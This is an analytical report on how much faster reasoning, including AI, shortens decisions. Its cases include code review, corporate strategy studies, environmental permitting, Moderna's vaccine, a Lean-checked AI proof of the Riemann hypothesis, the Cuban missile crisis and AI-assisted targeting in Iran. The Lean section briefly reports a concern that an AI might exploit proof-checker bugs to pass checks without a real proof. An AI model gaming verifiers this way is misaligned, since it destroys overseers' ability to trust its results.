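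A wait that doesn't depend on the writing time fits better. LinearB's *AI in software development*, which uses data on 8.1 million pull requests from teams in many countries, reports that a pull request written without AI waits 3.4 hours for its review to start. That wait alone makes a change take ten times as long if it took 23 minutes to write, but only 1.4 times as long if it took an eight-hour day. Pull requests from AI agents wait 17.6 hours. If an agent wrote a change in 20 minutes, that wait would make the change take more than 50 times as long.

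So tenfold is a believable figure for small changes, and the ratio will rise as coding gets faster, even if reviewers work as before. But the ratio is a poor guide to how many hours a firm would save by removing a layer. LinearB sells tools for managing this kind of work. The longer wait it reports for agents' requests may partly reflect what those requests contain, since reviewers may put off requests they expect to reject. In its data, only 32.7% of AI pull requests merged within 30 days, compared with 84.4% of unassisted ones. At the company He and colleagues studied, the two kinds merged at about the same rate.

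The saying is about adding a layer, but none of these studies added or removed one under controlled conditions. The company with the target came nearest when it began to approve some changes automatically. This shortened the wait for many changes, but He and colleagues don't estimate the saving separately. An automated layer need not slow work down. When Jellyfish gave 18 of its own engineers an AI reviewer, they got through more than twice as many pull requests without writing more code. Each request must then have contained less code on average, so the doubling reflects smaller requests more than extra work. A proper test would randomly assign similar changes to one approval or two, and record both the hours taken and the faults missed.

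### Small decisions that people can undo

Merging a pull request is a small decision that a developer can usually reverse, which helps to explain why a company could let so many changes through without a human reader. Suppose a change has a 5% chance of containing a fault, and finding and undoing the fault would take two hours. Skipping the review would then add six minutes of repair work on average, less time than most reviews take. If the same fault could leak customers' data, undoing the change wouldn't bring the data back, so a careful review would be worth a long wait.

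Software also has unusually good automatic tests, and a reviewer can check a change by running it. Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not carry over to other fields, since software is where generative AI is most advanced. It is hard to guess whether the numbers would overstate or understate the gains elsewhere. Fields without such tests may gain less from AI because people have to do more of the checking, but review may cause less delay at a firm that makes a few large decisions a year, because it doesn't have hundreds of them waiting for the same reviewer.

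## Studies of strategic decisions in companies and public bodies

Unlike software developers, executives rarely leave a timestamped record of decisions such as buying a rival or dropping a product line, so researchers usually have to ask the people involved when the process began and how it ended.

### Eight computer companies

Eisenhardt's 1984–85 study of eight microcomputer makers, each with 50 to 500 employees, is still the best-known study of fast strategic decisions. The researchers interviewed every member of each top management team, usually for an hour and a half to two hours. They asked the kind of questions a lawyer asks a witness, such as when the issue first came up and what the person did next. Eisenhardt then combined the accounts into a timeline for each decision. The study uses invented names for the firms.

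| Firm | Decision | Months | Options considered | Operations meetings per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zap | Form an alliance | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Forefront | New product | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Promise | New strategy | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Triumph | New strategy | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Triumph | New product | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
| Omicron | Whether to change strategy | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Omicron | Which strategy to adopt | 6 | 2 | 2 |
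| Neutron | Form an alliance | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Alpha | New product | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Presidential | New product | 18 | 2 | 0 |

Decisions at the first four firms took 2.4 months on average, and decisions at the other four took 12. (The article's text gives 2.8 and 14 months, which don't match the durations it lists, but the ratio is five to one either way.)

Eisenhardt found that quick deciders looked at more information and more options than slow ones, contrary to what earlier writers had assumed. The kind of information also mattered. The fast teams followed current figures such as orders, cash and stock, often daily or weekly. Zap ran a computer model of its operations every week, and the team began the alliance decision after projecting a cash shortage. Omicron's executives, by contrast, spent about six months on a forecast of technical trends.

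So the fast teams already knew much of what they needed when timing began, and the measured time leaves out some of their thinking. An AI system that monitored a firm's orders and competitors could shorten decisions in the same way, even if the later analysis took as long as before.

The fast teams also worked on several options at once. Zap negotiated with more than one possible partner while it arranged bank credit and prepared to sell shares to the public. When its first-choice partner withdrew, the president quickly made a deal with the second. Presidential spent nine months on a single product option, and when that collapsed it spent another five months searching for a new one. Comparing options side by side also made their weaknesses easier to see, so the fast teams could analyse each one briefly.

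The pattern has exceptions. Omicron considered two options at once in both of its decisions and was slow, while Triumph considered only two and still chose a product in six weeks.

### Settling an argument without full agreement

The fast teams argued roughly as much as the slow ones, but they had a way to end the argument, which a vice president at Promise called "consensus with qualification". Everyone discusses the choice and tries to agree. If they can't, the chief executive decides, often together with the executive whose department is most affected.

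At Forefront, some executives feared that a new product would take engineers away from a more innovative one. Others wanted the new product to counter a competitor, and a third group preferred to extend an existing product. The chief executive made the decision after a series of meetings, though some vice presidents still disagreed. Eisenhardt found that executives liked this way of deciding, because most wanted a say but didn't want to make choices outside their own area.

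The rule probably also works because it removes the reward for holding out, which is what drives a war of attrition. At Forefront, an executive who refused to agree would only have passed the decision to the chief executive.

At Presidential, everybody had to agree, which one executive said "essentially gave everyone veto power". The debate over whether to develop the product with an American partner lasted a year and ended after several opponents had left the company. If the other six months of the decision had been spent entirely on analysis, making the analysis ten times faster would have cut the total from 18 months to 12.6, a pass-through of 0.15. Some of those six months probably went on other things, which would lower the pass-through. However, better analysis might have shortened the debate by settling part of the argument.

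Giving one person all the power didn't guarantee speed either. Alpha's chief executive worked on a product plan largely by himself for most of a year, and his team rejected it when he presented it. With the annual meeting less than a month away, he made a snap decision to choose a different product without consulting anyone, but the whole process had taken a year.

Each fast team's chief executive also relied on an older or more experienced adviser. When Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, he hired a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. The fast teams tied each decision to budgets and schedules as they made it. In six weeks Triumph set a new strategy, chose a product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the firm's budget. Omicron took 18 months to settle on a strategy and still hadn't chosen its products.

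Eight firms are too few to show which of these habits sped up decisions. The fast teams had nearly all of them and the slow teams had few, so a single cause, such as a more capable chief executive, would fit the data just as well.

Relying on executives' memories is another weakness. Eisenhardt cites research showing that executives' accounts of recent major decisions change little over time, and colleagues at the same firm mostly agreed on the dates. Neither finding rules out lasting errors that colleagues share.

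### Do faster firms do better?

In the year after the interviews, Forefront's sales tripled, Promise's rose by 500% from a very small base, and Neutron went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls the evidence linking speed to performance "tenuous". It is a little stronger than that. Promise and Triumph were both losing money heavily when they made their quick decisions, so success probably didn't make their executives decisive. Omicron's sales rose by half under a new chief executive who, by his team's account, made decisions faster, though he made other changes too.

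In 1991 Judge and Miller studied decision speed in several kinds of business environment. Firms that considered many options at once decided faster in all of them, which supports one of Eisenhardt's more surprising findings. Faster decision-making was associated with better performance only in fast-changing environments.

According to Kownatzki, Walter and colleagues (2013), in *Corporate Control and the Speed of Strategic Business Unit Decision Making*, decision speed explained about 38% of the differences in sales growth and 42% of the differences in profitability among new biotechnology firms. Taken alone, those figures would correspond to correlations of 0.62 and 0.65.

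Later research points to a much smaller effect. In *Fast or Slow?*, Kolev, Dykes and colleagues (2025) combined 127 studies of how quickly firms decide, carry out their plans and respond to competitors. The average effect of decision speed on performance was 0.21. If that is a correlation, as is usual in such analyses, speed accounts for about 4% of the variation in performance between firms. Small studies tend to exaggerate effects, because only a large effect stands out from chance in a small sample, and researchers are more likely to publish it. The true effect also varies with the setting, so speed may really have helped unusually much in biotechnology in the 1980s.

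In *Strategic decision speed and firm performance*, Baum and Wally (2003) collected data from a larger sample of 318 chief executives between 1996 and 2000 and found that fast decision-making predicted later growth and profit. Measuring performance afterwards is an improvement because executives who already know that a firm did well may remember its decisions as fast. But Shepherd, Mooi and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast*, point out that the study used hypothetical choices. An executive considering a hypothetical acquisition doesn't have to persuade a finance director who opposes it.

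Baum and Wally found that firms with more centralised authority decided faster, whereas Eisenhardt found no such pattern. This may be because authority matters more when executives only have to make up their own minds than when they also have to persuade a team.

Leaving out firms that close can also distort the comparison. Suppose that 30 of every 100 fast firms fail and the rest grow by 20%, while 10 of every 100 slow firms fail and the rest grow by 12%. A researcher who studied only the survivors would conclude that speed helps growth. If each failure is counted as a loss of 100%, the fast firms shrink by 16% on average and the slow ones grow by about 1%. These numbers are invented, but a 2005 study by Forbes found that new firms that decided quickly were more likely to close. Eisenhardt's study largely avoids this problem because she interviewed Neutron's executives before the company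 failed.

Shepherd and colleagues studied 117 strategic decisions at British firms. They asked different executives about a decision's speed and its quality, so that one person's general opinion couldn't affect both answers. Whether speed helped depended mainly on how much room for growth the firm's market offered. They argue that a firm in a growing market can correct a hasty choice that might ruin a firm in a poor market. A fast-changing market was therefore not enough reason by itself to decide quickly.

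In large companies, a business unit often needs headquarters to approve its plans, a step that Eisenhardt's firms didn't have. Kownatzki and colleagues studied five multinational groups and found that units decided faster when headquarters set clear goals, rewarded results and controlled how the unit reached its decisions. Units decided more slowly when headquarters imposed a strategy. Headquarters' attempts to settle the units' conflicts had no effect on speed, which suggests that teams need their own way to resolve disagreements.

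A study of new chief executives described by the Mendoza School of Business at the University of Notre Dame found that financial analysts began to react badly after about 35 days without a major strategic move, but most new chief executives took more than 200 days to reveal one. At troubled companies, analysts disliked both haste and delay. The 200 days are counted to the announcement of a strategy, which the chief executive may have chosen months earlier.

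These studies show that firms in the same industry, with similar technology, can differ fivefold in decision time because of how they organise the work. None of them measured how fast anyone was thinking, so they can't be used to estimate how much decision time would fall if people thought faster.

### When speed creates a need for more speed

Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002), in *The speed trap*, followed an Internet start-up for 19 months. Some of the company's need for speed came from its own earlier emphasis on speed, although managers usually attribute that need to the market.

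For example, a hypothetical firm picks a product in a week and promises customers a launch date. The date leaves three days to choose a supplier. The first supplier proves unreliable, so the firm has one day to choose another. Each quick decision leaves less time for the next. To an outside observer, the firm would seem to be responding well to a demanding market, but a slower first decision would have made the later ones less urgent.

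If AI starts a cycle like this, decisions could become much faster without necessarily getting better. Decision times also fall a lot in the model of a single decision-maker whose delays become more harmful as everyone speeds up.

The start-up eventually went bankrupt, but one case can't show how much its pace contributed. Many other Internet companies also went bankrupt around that time, including some that probably deliberated carefully. The study is more convincing on how the pressure built up, because the researchers observed it firsthand.

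### Managers who use AI

Most studies of managers' AI use rely on participants' estimates of the time they save, or on timings of short tasks. Few studies directly measure the time from the first deliberate action to a commitment, so nobody yet has good figures for how much AI shortens a strategic decision.

An experiment published in *Harvard Business Review* in 2025 measured the quality of forecasts rather than the speed of decisions. More than 300 managers and executives forecast Nvidia's share price a month ahead, then either discussed it with colleagues or consulted ChatGPT, and forecast again. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and more confident, and their forecasts were worse than those of the discussion group. One share price over a short period is a narrow test, and newer models may give better advice. Still, if AI makes managers more confident without making them more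 accurate, they will stop deliberating too soon, which will look like an improvement in a study that measures only time.

Omicron's first decision shows why the speed of a whole process can't be judged from one timed task. The decision took a year. Suppose that year included the six-month forecast of technical trends. If AI had produced the forecast ten times faster and nothing else had delayed the team, the decision would have taken 6.6 months instead of 12, a pass-through of 0.26. But the executives agreed only after the vice president who led the opposition had left. If the faster forecast hadn't changed the date he left, the pass-through would have been zero.

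### Environmental review in the United States

Public bodies often must follow a procedure with published dates, which makes it easier to measure how long part of the process takes. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a pipeline or a mine on public land, before deciding. Most actions need only a brief check, and fewer than one in a hundred needs a full environmental impact statement.

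The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees federal environmental reviews, examined 1,276 full environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018. The reviews took an average of 4.5 years, and a median of 3.5, from the opening notice to the final decision. Just under 60% of the time passed before the agency published a draft. Turning the draft into a final statement, including answering public comments, took a little over 30%, and the rest passed between the final statement and the decision.

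Those dates don't show how long the writing took, because the first stage also includes fieldwork, engineering changes, consultation with other agencies, and waiting for the company behind the project to supply information. If writing takes up half of that stage, or about 16 months of a 54-month review, then writing ten times faster would cut the review to about 40 months, a pass-through of 0.13.

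Measured gains from AI are smaller so far. In early 2026, OpenAI and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, tested AI agents on sections of these documents and estimated that the agents could cut drafting time by up to 15%. Under the same assumption about writing, that would save a little over two months, or about 4% of the review. The test timed sections, not whole reviews, and better models should save more. AI can also sort public comments, but it makes long objections easier to write.

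Changes to the rules have had more visible effects. In 2023 Congress set a two-year limit for full statements, and the White House council put the median time for those finished in 2024 at about 2.2 years. Some of the apparent improvement may come from agencies doing part of the work before they issue the notice that starts the clock. In April 2025 the Interior Department announced emergency procedures that allow 28 days for a full statement on certain energy and mining projects, and 14 days for a shorter assessment. The next month it approved a uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day assessment. Agencies did not become many times better at analysis that spring, so nearly all of the reduction must have come from doing less work, doing it beforehand or not waiting.

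Lawsuits can add years after the decision. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours faster permitting, studied cases that reached the federal appeals courts between 2013 and 2022. On average, these cases ended 4.2 years after the agency published its review, and agencies won about 80% of them. Only the most stubborn disputes get that far, so most projects are delayed far less. But the threat of a lawsuit also leads agencies to write longer reviews to protect themselves in court. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies, which may shorten both the reviews and the lawsuits. A faster drafting tool, however, could tempt agencies to add pages.

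Some of this time goes to gathering useful information. A survey for a rare plant may have to wait until the plant flowers. Consultation brings in specialists on endangered species or historic sites, and a comment period lets nearby residents point out a well or a flood risk that the agency missed. The Supreme Court said in 1989 that the law prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action", so it doesn't oblige an agency to choose the least harmful option.

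Bernanke's rule for waiting gives a rough test of whether such a delay is worthwhile. Federal rules used to require at least 45 days for comments on a draft. If the delay costs a project $7.5 million and a comment could prevent $150 million of damage, the comment period is worthwhile if the chance of such a comment is above 5%. Many projects will fall below that figure and some will be far above it, but the agency may not know which until the comments arrive. A month spent waiting for a signature that nobody doubts is harder to justify, because the wait is unlikely to reveal anything that would change the decision.

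### Scientists with more ideas than experiments

A research group has to decide which hypotheses to test and which results are reliable enough for others to build on. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. They put most of that time back into research. Yet 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

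A backlog of untested hypotheses can grow even when testing continues at the same pace. If a laboratory comes up with ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI raises the number of hypotheses to 12 and the laboratory still tests eight, the backlog grows by four. Hypotheses tested in turn will wait longer. But scientists, unlike an office that must answer every application, can drop the weak ideas and test the best of a larger pool. The growing backlog could therefore mean slower answers or better experiments, and we can't tell which from the survey.

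AI speeds up some research tasks more than others. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that it helps less in the laboratory, where cells still need time to grow. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that tasks AI may not yet do well still hold back discovery. For the quarter of scientists whose backlog shrank, AI may also have sped up testing or helped them rule out poor ideas.

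The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, and METR's work with programmers showed how wrong such estimates can be. Google, which led the study with its subsidiary Google DeepMind and a group at MIT, sells AI. The backlog figure is therefore somewhat more believable than the time savings, because it is less flattering to AI.

Records of scientists' AI use don't rely on memory. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for a clarification, a check or a revision, and they did so more often when the task needed more expertise. The scientists probably checked more than this, because the chats don't show when someone reran a calculation or repeated an experiment.

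## Four cases: a vaccine, a proof, a nuclear crisis and a bombing campaign

Dated records can show where the time in a single decision went, which averages over hundreds of scientists or firms don't show. Good records exist for Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the Cuban missile crisis. The public record of the 2026 bombing of Iran is much thinner, but press reports describe a check that apparently failed, which the other three cases lack.

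### Moderna's vaccine

Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. Two days later, the American biotechnology company Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health had settled the design of a vaccine. The US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), authorised the vaccine for emergency use in December.

| Date in 2020 | Event | Days since previous event |
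|---|---|---|
| 11 January | Scientists publish the virus's sequence | – |
| 13 January | Moderna and the government scientists settle the design | 2 |
| 16 March | The first volunteer receives a dose | 63 |
| 27 July | The final trial begins | 133 |
| 30 November | Moderna reports the main result and applies for authorisation | 126 |
| 18 December | The FDA authorises the vaccine | 18 |

Design took two of the 342 days, or 0.6%, so an instant design would have brought authorisation forward by two days.

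Those two days don't include the years of earlier thinking. By 2017, researchers working on related coronaviruses had found a way to hold the spike protein, which these viruses use to enter cells, in the shape that best prepares the immune system. In January 2020 the designers mostly had to apply a known method to a new sequence. Eisenhardt's fast executives had a similar advantage, because they were already tracking the figures they would need when a decision came up.

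If the design had taken six months without this preparation, the whole process would have lasted about 522 days. On that assumption, designing the vaccine 91 times faster made the whole process 1.5 times faster, a pass-through of 0.09.

Moderna and the government saved most of the time by overlapping stages that usually follow one another. The first human trial began before researchers had finished testing whether the vaccine protected animals. A second trial, with 600 people, started in late May while the first was still running, and the final trial, with about 30,000, started before either had ended. Moderna also used government money to expand production before anybody knew whether the vaccine worked. If it had failed, the money would have been wasted, but nobody would have received an untested vaccine. The previous record for developing a new vaccine was about four years, for mumps in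 the 1960s.

Volunteers received two doses four weeks apart, and the researchers counted infections only from two weeks after the second dose. So no volunteer could contribute to the main result until six weeks after joining, which was 7 September for the earliest volunteers.

The trial then had to wait for participants to fall ill. The plan called for 151 cases of COVID-19, enough to show whether the vaccine was useful. The placebo group had about 14,000 people and an infection rate of 56.5 cases per 1,000 people per year, or about 66 cases a month. If the virus had been half as common, collecting the same number of cases would have taken twice as long. The autumn wave of infections shortened the wait. Moderna announced a first result from 95 cases on 16 November and the main result two weeks later from 196 cases, 185 in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group.

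A trial twice as large would have collected cases twice as fast, but it couldn't have shortened the six weeks or the safety check. In October the FDA said it wanted at least half the volunteers to have been followed for two months after their second dose. Moderna reached that point at about the same time as its main result, so faster infections alone would have saved little time.

Critics still argue about whether the process could have been shorter. Some wanted "challenge trials", in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers instead of waiting for them to catch the virus. These would probably have shown early whether the vaccine worked in healthy young adults, but not in the elderly, who were most at risk. Researchers also needed time to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and Britain's first COVID-19 challenge trial did not infect a volunteer until March 2021. Others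 objected to the 18 days of review at the end, when more than 2,000 Americans were dying of the disease each day. Regulators spent part of that time re-analysing Moderna's data and preparing a public meeting of outside experts.

The German company CureVac's experience shows why a large trial was necessary. CureVac also started work on an mRNA vaccine against the new virus in early 2020, and early results in people were promising enough to justify a trial with about 40,000 participants. In June 2021, the vaccine proved only 47% effective in that trial, compared with 94% for Moderna's. In 2020 nobody could reliably predict such a difference without waiting for participants to become infected, though AI might be able to today.

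### The Riemann hypothesis

Checking a proof doesn't require waiting for people to fall ill, as a vaccine trial does, and computers can now do much of the work. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, without a conventional paper.

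| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | A journal publishes the formal statement of the hypothesis |
| 6 October 2026 | OpenAI announces a result that Alpöge's own timeline starts from |
| 16 November | Alpöge and Claude complete the argument |
| 20 November | Alpöge releases the proof |
| 21 November | The Lean community certifies it |
| 25 November | Anthropic staff and Claude post a version of about 76,000 lines |

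The October and November dates for finding the argument come from Alpöge's announcement, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. They imply about 41 days of thinking, followed by four days before release and one day of checking. By that count, thinking took 89% of the 46 days. If it had been ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the total would have fallen to about nine days, a pass-through of 0.70.

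The real effort probably took longer than 41 days. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic had asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. That attempt failed, but it raised the share of the relevant points proven to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. If the thinking had taken six months, the pass-through would rise to 0.91, because checking would be a smaller share of the total.

### What Lean checks

A proof in Lean consists of very small steps. A program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't. The check doesn't depend on what the theorem is about, so a valid proof will pass even if the theorem written in Lean isn't the one its author meant to prove.

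Eight days before Alpöge's release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had explained in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) what to ask about AI-written Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answers his questions for the new proof:

| Question | Answer for the Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean? | Experts had already vetted it |
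| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it |
| Does the code prove that statement and not a different one? | Two independent programs compared them |
| Is every step valid? | Several independently written checkers accepted the proof |

The machine checks were quick. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, records that two independent kernels accepted the whole proof before midnight (UTC) on the day of release. The mathematician Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own check of all 175,187 files finished without errors the next day.

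Using several checkers matters because a kernel can contain bugs too, and programs written separately, in different languages, are unlikely to share the same one. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in kernel bugs that year, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof, though Breitner has not seen one do so without being told to. He had just finished a checker with a proof that it can't accept a false theorem.

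People still have to judge the statement. Buzzard gives two lines of Lean that look like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least three. But whole numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the Lean version is false. Lean would accept it as well-formed, though nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because a proof of it would pass every machine check.

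Sometimes the Lean code proves a correct statement that isn't the paper's main theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard found that in around 38 cases the code did not state the main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. A reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

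The time the human check takes depends on the definitions in the statement, not on the length of the proof. The formal statement of the Hodge conjecture relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib, Lean's shared and carefully checked library. A recent machine-checked classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of symmetry, relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all.

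The Riemann hypothesis was comparatively easy to check because Loeffler and Stoll had already put its statement into Mathlib, as described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). They submitted the paper in March 2025, and the journal accepted it 109 days later. The slowest part of the check was therefore finished more than a year before the proof existed. The one-day certification is a poor guide to how long mathematicians would need to check a theorem whose statement uses unfamiliar definitions.

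Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't verify an explanation of it written in ordinary language. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on fluid flow did not match the written proof beside it. Readers could trust the theorem but not the written argument for it. Alpöge's proof has no written version, so this problem doesn't arise.

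### The Kepler conjecture took sixteen years to check

In 1998 the American mathematician Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. He had worked on it for about six years, partly with his student Samuel Ferguson. The proof ran to about 250 pages, with three gigabytes of computer programs and data.

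The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Hales's proof to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003 they reported that they were "99% certain" it was correct but could not check all the computer calculations. Hales then began a formal proof that a machine could check in full, and his team finished it in August 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) estimates that the formal proof, at roughly 500,000 lines, took about 20 work-years.

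| Stage | Kepler conjecture | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the argument | About 6 years | About 6 weeks, after earlier attempts |
| Refereeing by people | About 5 years, without full certification | None before certification |
| Writing the formal proof | 11 years | Done before release |
| Final certification | Part of the formal project | 1 day |

If Hales had found his argument ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the time from start to formal proof would have fallen from 22 years to 16.6, a pass-through of 0.12. The pass-through is 0.29 if we count only the time up to the referees' report. Both are well below the 0.70 for the Riemann hypothesis.

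The comparison slightly overstates the role of the checking software. Proof assistants (programs like Lean) already existed in 1998, but Hales's team needed 11 years because people had to translate the argument into a form the programs could read. The biggest change is that AI now does that translation quickly. Hales reports that Anthropic's 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 11 days.

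Lines of code exaggerate the difference in output, since AI proofs can be very wordy. The version of the Riemann proof posted on 25 November is over 200 times shorter than the original. Rubinstein's group ran its own machine checks on the shorter version, and all had passed by the next day.

AI can also speed up the search for errors in ordinary written proofs. On the day Alpöge released his proof, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same result by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked without AI. Torres reports that another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after it was posted, several readers had used AI models to find problems in it. But finding one mistake is much easier than showing that there are none, and Mowshowitz notes that Masullo himself described the draft as far from ready.

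### Certified but not understood

The dispute over the Riemann proof is about whether a correct proof is enough. Nobody serious disputes that the proof is correct. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, notes that it could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs at once.

*AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that people must be able to share, follow and learn from a proof. By that standard, the decision to accept this one is still pending. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying "we don't even know why the theorem is true". In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a number theorist who blogs as Persiflage calls the proof amazing but reminds students that understanding is the goal.

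People are using AI to help explain the proof. By 22 November, Rubinstein had a 265-page draft written with three AI systems. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but relies on the Lean code to prove each of them. Landymore reports in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that a full written version would be about 60,000 pages. People may still understand the proof quite soon. By 19 October, human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

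When the proof counts as finished depends on how someone wants to use the theorem. A mathematician who only needs to cite it could do so from 21 November. One who wants to adapt its methods to another problem has to wait for the explanation, and the pass-through could be much lower for that person.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Kennedy administration could not test its response to the Cuban missile crisis in advance. An American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962, and President John F. Kennedy learned of them on the morning of 16 October, the first of the crisis's thirteen days.

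| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 October | Kennedy's advisers meet; most discussion favours an air strike |
| 20 October | Kennedy chooses a naval blockade |
| 22 October | He announces it on television |
| 24 October | The blockade takes effect |
| 26 October | The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offers to withdraw the missiles if the US promises not to invade Cuba |
| 27 October | A second message also demands that American missiles leave Turkey; a Soviet missile shoots down a spy plane over Cuba |
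| 28 October | Khrushchev announces the withdrawal |

Kennedy and his advisers took about four days to choose the blockade. They spent two more preparing the navy, the allies and the speech. They spent the last six mainly waiting for the Soviets and bargaining with them, although the advisers kept arguing throughout. If the first four days had been pure thought and the advisers had thought ten times faster, the crisis would have lasted 8.4 days instead of 12, a pass-through of about 0.15. This assumes they would have made the same choice and Khrushchev would have taken just as long to give way.

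The advisers used the four days mainly to change their minds. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had already suggested a blockade on the first day, but Kennedy at first expected to bomb at least the missile sites. Later in the week the advisers split into groups, wrote out the case for each plan, and criticised one another's papers.

They changed their minds for several reasons. The air force could not promise to destroy every missile, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. A blockade also left the other options open, because the president could still order an air strike if it failed, but he could not take back a strike. In Bernanke's terms, waiting preserved the chance to use later news.

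Robert Kennedy later wrote in *Thirteen Days* that if the president and his advisers had only had twenty-four hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. The recordings of the first day's meetings support this claim, since an air strike was then the most favored option. But the recordings also show that Robert Kennedy took a harder line in some meetings than his book suggests, and that on the first day he wondered aloud about finding a pretext for an invasion. Nobody can know whether the president would have ordered the strike if he had faced a deadline that evening.

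His remark is about having less time, not about thinking faster. People who could argue ten times faster might have gone through the same four days of debate in about ten hours. But some of what changed their minds was new information, including photographs taken after the first meeting, which faster thinking could not have produced sooner. Tired or frightened people may also need a night's sleep before they reconsider.

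Deliberating also gave the Soviets time to make more of the missiles ready to fire, which is partly why some advisers, including the former secretary of state Dean Acheson, wanted to attack early. The Americans learned only decades later that Soviet forces in Cuba already had dozens of short-range nuclear weapons and might have used them against an invasion. This makes the slower choice look wiser in hindsight than anyone could have shown at the time, and Acheson himself put the outcome down to "plain dumb luck".

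### Messages slower than missiles

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October took nearly twelve hours to get from the American embassy in Moscow to Washington. Staff had to translate it, encode it and send it in sections. The Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled that a Western Union messenger collected his coded telegrams by bicycle. By the end of the crisis both governments were using public radio for urgent messages because it was faster. In one thought experiment about fast technological change, the crisis lasts a tenth as long. Sending the letter at the same speed would then have taken more than a third of the crisis.

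Slow messages also left decisions to people on the spot. On 27 October, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down the American plane without approval from Moscow, killing its pilot. That evening Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that the United States needed an answer the next day, and privately promised that the missiles in Turkey would be removed. Khrushchev's reply came over the radio about thirteen hours later. The concession and the deadline probably did more to end the stalemate than further analysis could have, as the war of attrition model would predict.

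In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which opened on 30 August. The hotline, often pictured as a red telephone, carried typed messages that each side wrote in its own language. Officials chose text partly because a leader speaking on the telephone might misunderstand a translation or answer without thinking. The line delivered messages faster without forcing anyone to reply faster, so leaders could use the time saved to deliberate.

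### The first day of the war on Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The American military used Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and uses AI to help choose targets. Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. The same day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), and at least 123 of the dead were children.

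| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The missiles hit the school |
| March | The military opens an investigation |
| July | Lawmakers demand its findings |
| September | Bloomberg reports on the unreleased review |
| 23 October | The retired general David Petraeus says he believes a human made the final decision |
| 26 November | The Pentagon has still not published its findings |

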